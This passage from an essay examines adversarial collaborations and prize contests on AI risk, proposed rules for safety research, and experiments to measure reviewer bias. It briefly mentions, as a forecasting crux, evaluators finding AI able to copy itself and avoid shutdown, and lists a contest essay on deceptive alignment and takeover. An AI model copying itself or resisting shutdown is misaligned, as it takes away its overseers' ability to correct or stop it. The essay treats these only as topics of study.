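In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, or to design a study that both sides consider fair. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one from 2023 between 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

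| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused even these small changes. The worried group's median odds were about 333 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 208 times at the end.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

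The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best cruxes that would be resolved by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But they expected one of their top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The institute points out that if people knew of a question likely to bring them together, they would probably already disagree less.

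People who already know the main arguments have little reason to change their views when they hear them again, so the lack of movement doesn't prove bias. One reader of the results thought the worried group's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, despite long arguments, counted against that group. The reader added that the group had more to lose by changing its mind, since its beliefs made its work seem extremely important. The failure to persuade is somewhat weaker evidence now that superforecasters have done so badly on AI progress.

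Collaborations that end in a joint experiment may do more to reduce the influence of prior beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third said they had changed their views, a quarter said they hadn't, and the rest gave more complicated answers. One said they had discovered that their own team's choice of analysis was part of the reason the two sides' results conflicted. But nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so these projects probably went better than most would.

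Working with a critic may help most before anyone collects data. If Apple's researchers had designed their puzzles with a critic like Lawsen, someone might have noticed that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The two sides could also have agreed on how much space the models needed for their answers, so that neither could change its explanation afterward.

### Paying people to change a funder's mind

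Two funders tried to counter the pressure to agree with them by offering money for good objections. One of them, the Future Fund, was a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022, it offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its beliefs about AI, with larger prizes for larger changes. It also planned to have superforecasters review some entries in case its own judges missed a good one. FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and Beckstead, who had helped run the Future Fund, wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

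Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six winners, who shared $225,000:

| Prize | Winning essays |
|---|---|
| $50,000 each | *AGI and the EMH*; *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* |
| $37,500 each | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*; *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* |
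| $25,000 each | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*; *'Dissolving' AI Risk* |

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for the institute's 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

Only the first essay was mainly about when powerful AI would arrive. It argued that investors who expected such AI soon, whether safe or catastrophic, would save less and push interest rates up, and that rates showed no sign of this. The other five were about the dangers of AI, so the contest is better evidence that the funder would reward doubts about AI risk than that it would reward claims about AI's limits.

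Several readers disputed the judging. Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates and was confused that it had won. Another commenter, Daniel_Eth, thought it was already obvious that markets didn't expect AGI. Matthew Barnett replied that testing even an obvious theory is useful, though he doubted that expectations of AGI would necessarily raise interest rates. Zach Stein-Perlman called the method of *'Dissolving' AI Risk* doomed, and worried that people would trust the winners because Open Philanthropy was prestigious. Jaime Sevilla objected mainly that the same essay treated forecasts about each step toward catastrophe as independent.

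Readers also asked whether the essays had changed anyone's mind. Schukraft replied that they shouldn't be seen as "collectively moving our views a ton", and that the judges didn't agree with everything in them. One reader was upset that the choice of winners made the funder look less worried about AI just as the danger was becoming urgent.

The contest rewarded people for disagreeing with a powerful funder, which an ordinary karma system may not do. But if judges reward essays for changing their beliefs, their priors can influence the result. A judge who easily thinks of objections to an unwelcome essay will be less persuaded by it and may give it less money. Funders could check for this by using judges with opposing views and publishing each judge's probabilities before and after reading each essay.

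### Proposed rules for AI safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes eight rules for research that claims to make AI safer. They would require researchers to report failures as well as successes, match the strength of their claims to the evidence, and get at least one independent team to try to disprove any major safety claim. Expert critics would also review claims by default, so welcome claims would face some of the scrutiny that readers now save for unwelcome ones. Researchers could withhold dangerous details if they listed what was missing and explained why.

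Navaie examined ten papers to see how common such practices already were. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some detail, but none cited an independent test of its central claim.

The 95% confidence interval for that last result runs from 0% to 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field. This is plausible, but Navaie was the only person who classified the papers, and the result supports one of the proposed rules. The papers also came from four areas, with only one on robustness. The method would also miss later replications, because a paper can't cite a test published after it. Navaie acknowledges the small sample and single coder, and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder. If none of 30 had independent verification, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

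Under the proposed rules, researchers would treat every safety claim as false until it survived serious testing. Many safety claims are about a model's limits, such as "this model cannot help make a weapon", so the rules could require more evidence for these than for claims that a model is dangerous. Requiring more evidence may be sensible before a model's release, but it is no reason to rate a study's method lower. Nobody has yet tested whether the rules would make reviewers fairer.

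### Testing AI researchers and forum users

Researchers could run the first section's two-version experiment with invented posts, such as the study of simulated factories. In some pairs, the version claiming a limit on AI should report the positive result, so that a preference for positive results isn't mistaken for enthusiasm for AI.

A few weeks before readers see the posts, researchers would ask them how likely they think each claim is, mixing in other questions to disguise the purpose. Readers would then get one version of each post at random, rate the method exactly as described, estimate the chance of a hidden flaw, and say how likely they now think the claim is. The last answer would help show whether they had counted their priors twice. If skeptics and enthusiasts agree about how such tests go wrong, the same result should multiply their odds on the claim by about the same amount.

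Both versions would contain the same planted errors, some easy to spot and some difficult, and none dependent on the result. Researchers could then measure how carefully readers looked for errors separately from how harshly they judged the ones they found.

Two computer science experiments on peer review could serve as models for studying parts of this question. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) reproduced a machine learning conference's review process with 19 real preprints to test for bias against resubmitted papers. Liu and colleagues had 108 researchers review a fake paper for a mock conference. Some first saw a version whose main graph appeared to have frozen, which made the results look weak, and then saw the correct graph. The experiment showed no sign that these reviewers stuck too closely to their first scores.

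The number of readers needed depends on how small a bias the experiment should detect. For an 80% chance of finding a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

| Readers in each group | Smallest difference the experiment would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 14 | 1.06 standard deviations |
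| 54 | 0.54 |
| 174 | 0.30 |
| 392 | 0.20 |

With groups of about 14, like those in Mahoney's experiment, researchers would usually miss anything but a huge bias. If Liu and colleagues split their reviewers evenly, they could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. To detect a difference that small within each camp, researchers would need 174 skeptics and 174 enthusiasts for each version, or 696 people. Combining the camps would let them detect an agreement effect even if each camp favored its own side by only about 0.21 standard deviations. Groups of 174 would also be large enough to detect an increase from 20% to 35% in the share of readers who catch an error when the results are unwelcome.

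If a third of the people invited took part, as in Koehler's survey, researchers would need to invite about 2,100. A conference with 18,000 reviewers could invite that many. It would be harder on LessWrong, where only 558 people answered the 2023 survey and skeptics may be scarce. Having each person read several posts would help, although they might guess the study's purpose after two or three.

### Consent and deception on a live forum

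Publishing the fake posts on a real forum would be unfair to readers who hadn't agreed to take part. A safety team might believe a fake result about what a model can't do, and people might keep citing it after the researchers corrected it. The posts would also take attention away from real ones, and users might trust the forum less once they found out.

Some deception may be necessary, because people who know that an experiment is about bias will probably try to appear fair. Liu and colleagues, with approval from their university's ethics board, told participants that a technical error had frozen the graph. A forum could similarly recruit volunteers for studies whose exact purpose they would learn only afterward. The volunteers would read the posts on a private copy of the site, and the researchers would identify every invented result at the end. But volunteers may be more careful than ordinary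 voters, so the experiment might underestimate bias on the live forum.

Researchers could avoid showing readers false claims by using real, unpublished papers. A random half of the readers would see each paper without its results, like Mahoney's no-results group, and the other half would see the full paper. If skeptics who saw a limit paper's results rated its method higher than skeptics who didn't, and enthusiasts showed the reverse pattern, the difference would show an agreement effect. This design wouldn't reveal how the same readers would have judged the opposite result. Instead of planting errors, the researchers could use early drafts containing mistakes that the authors had since corrected.
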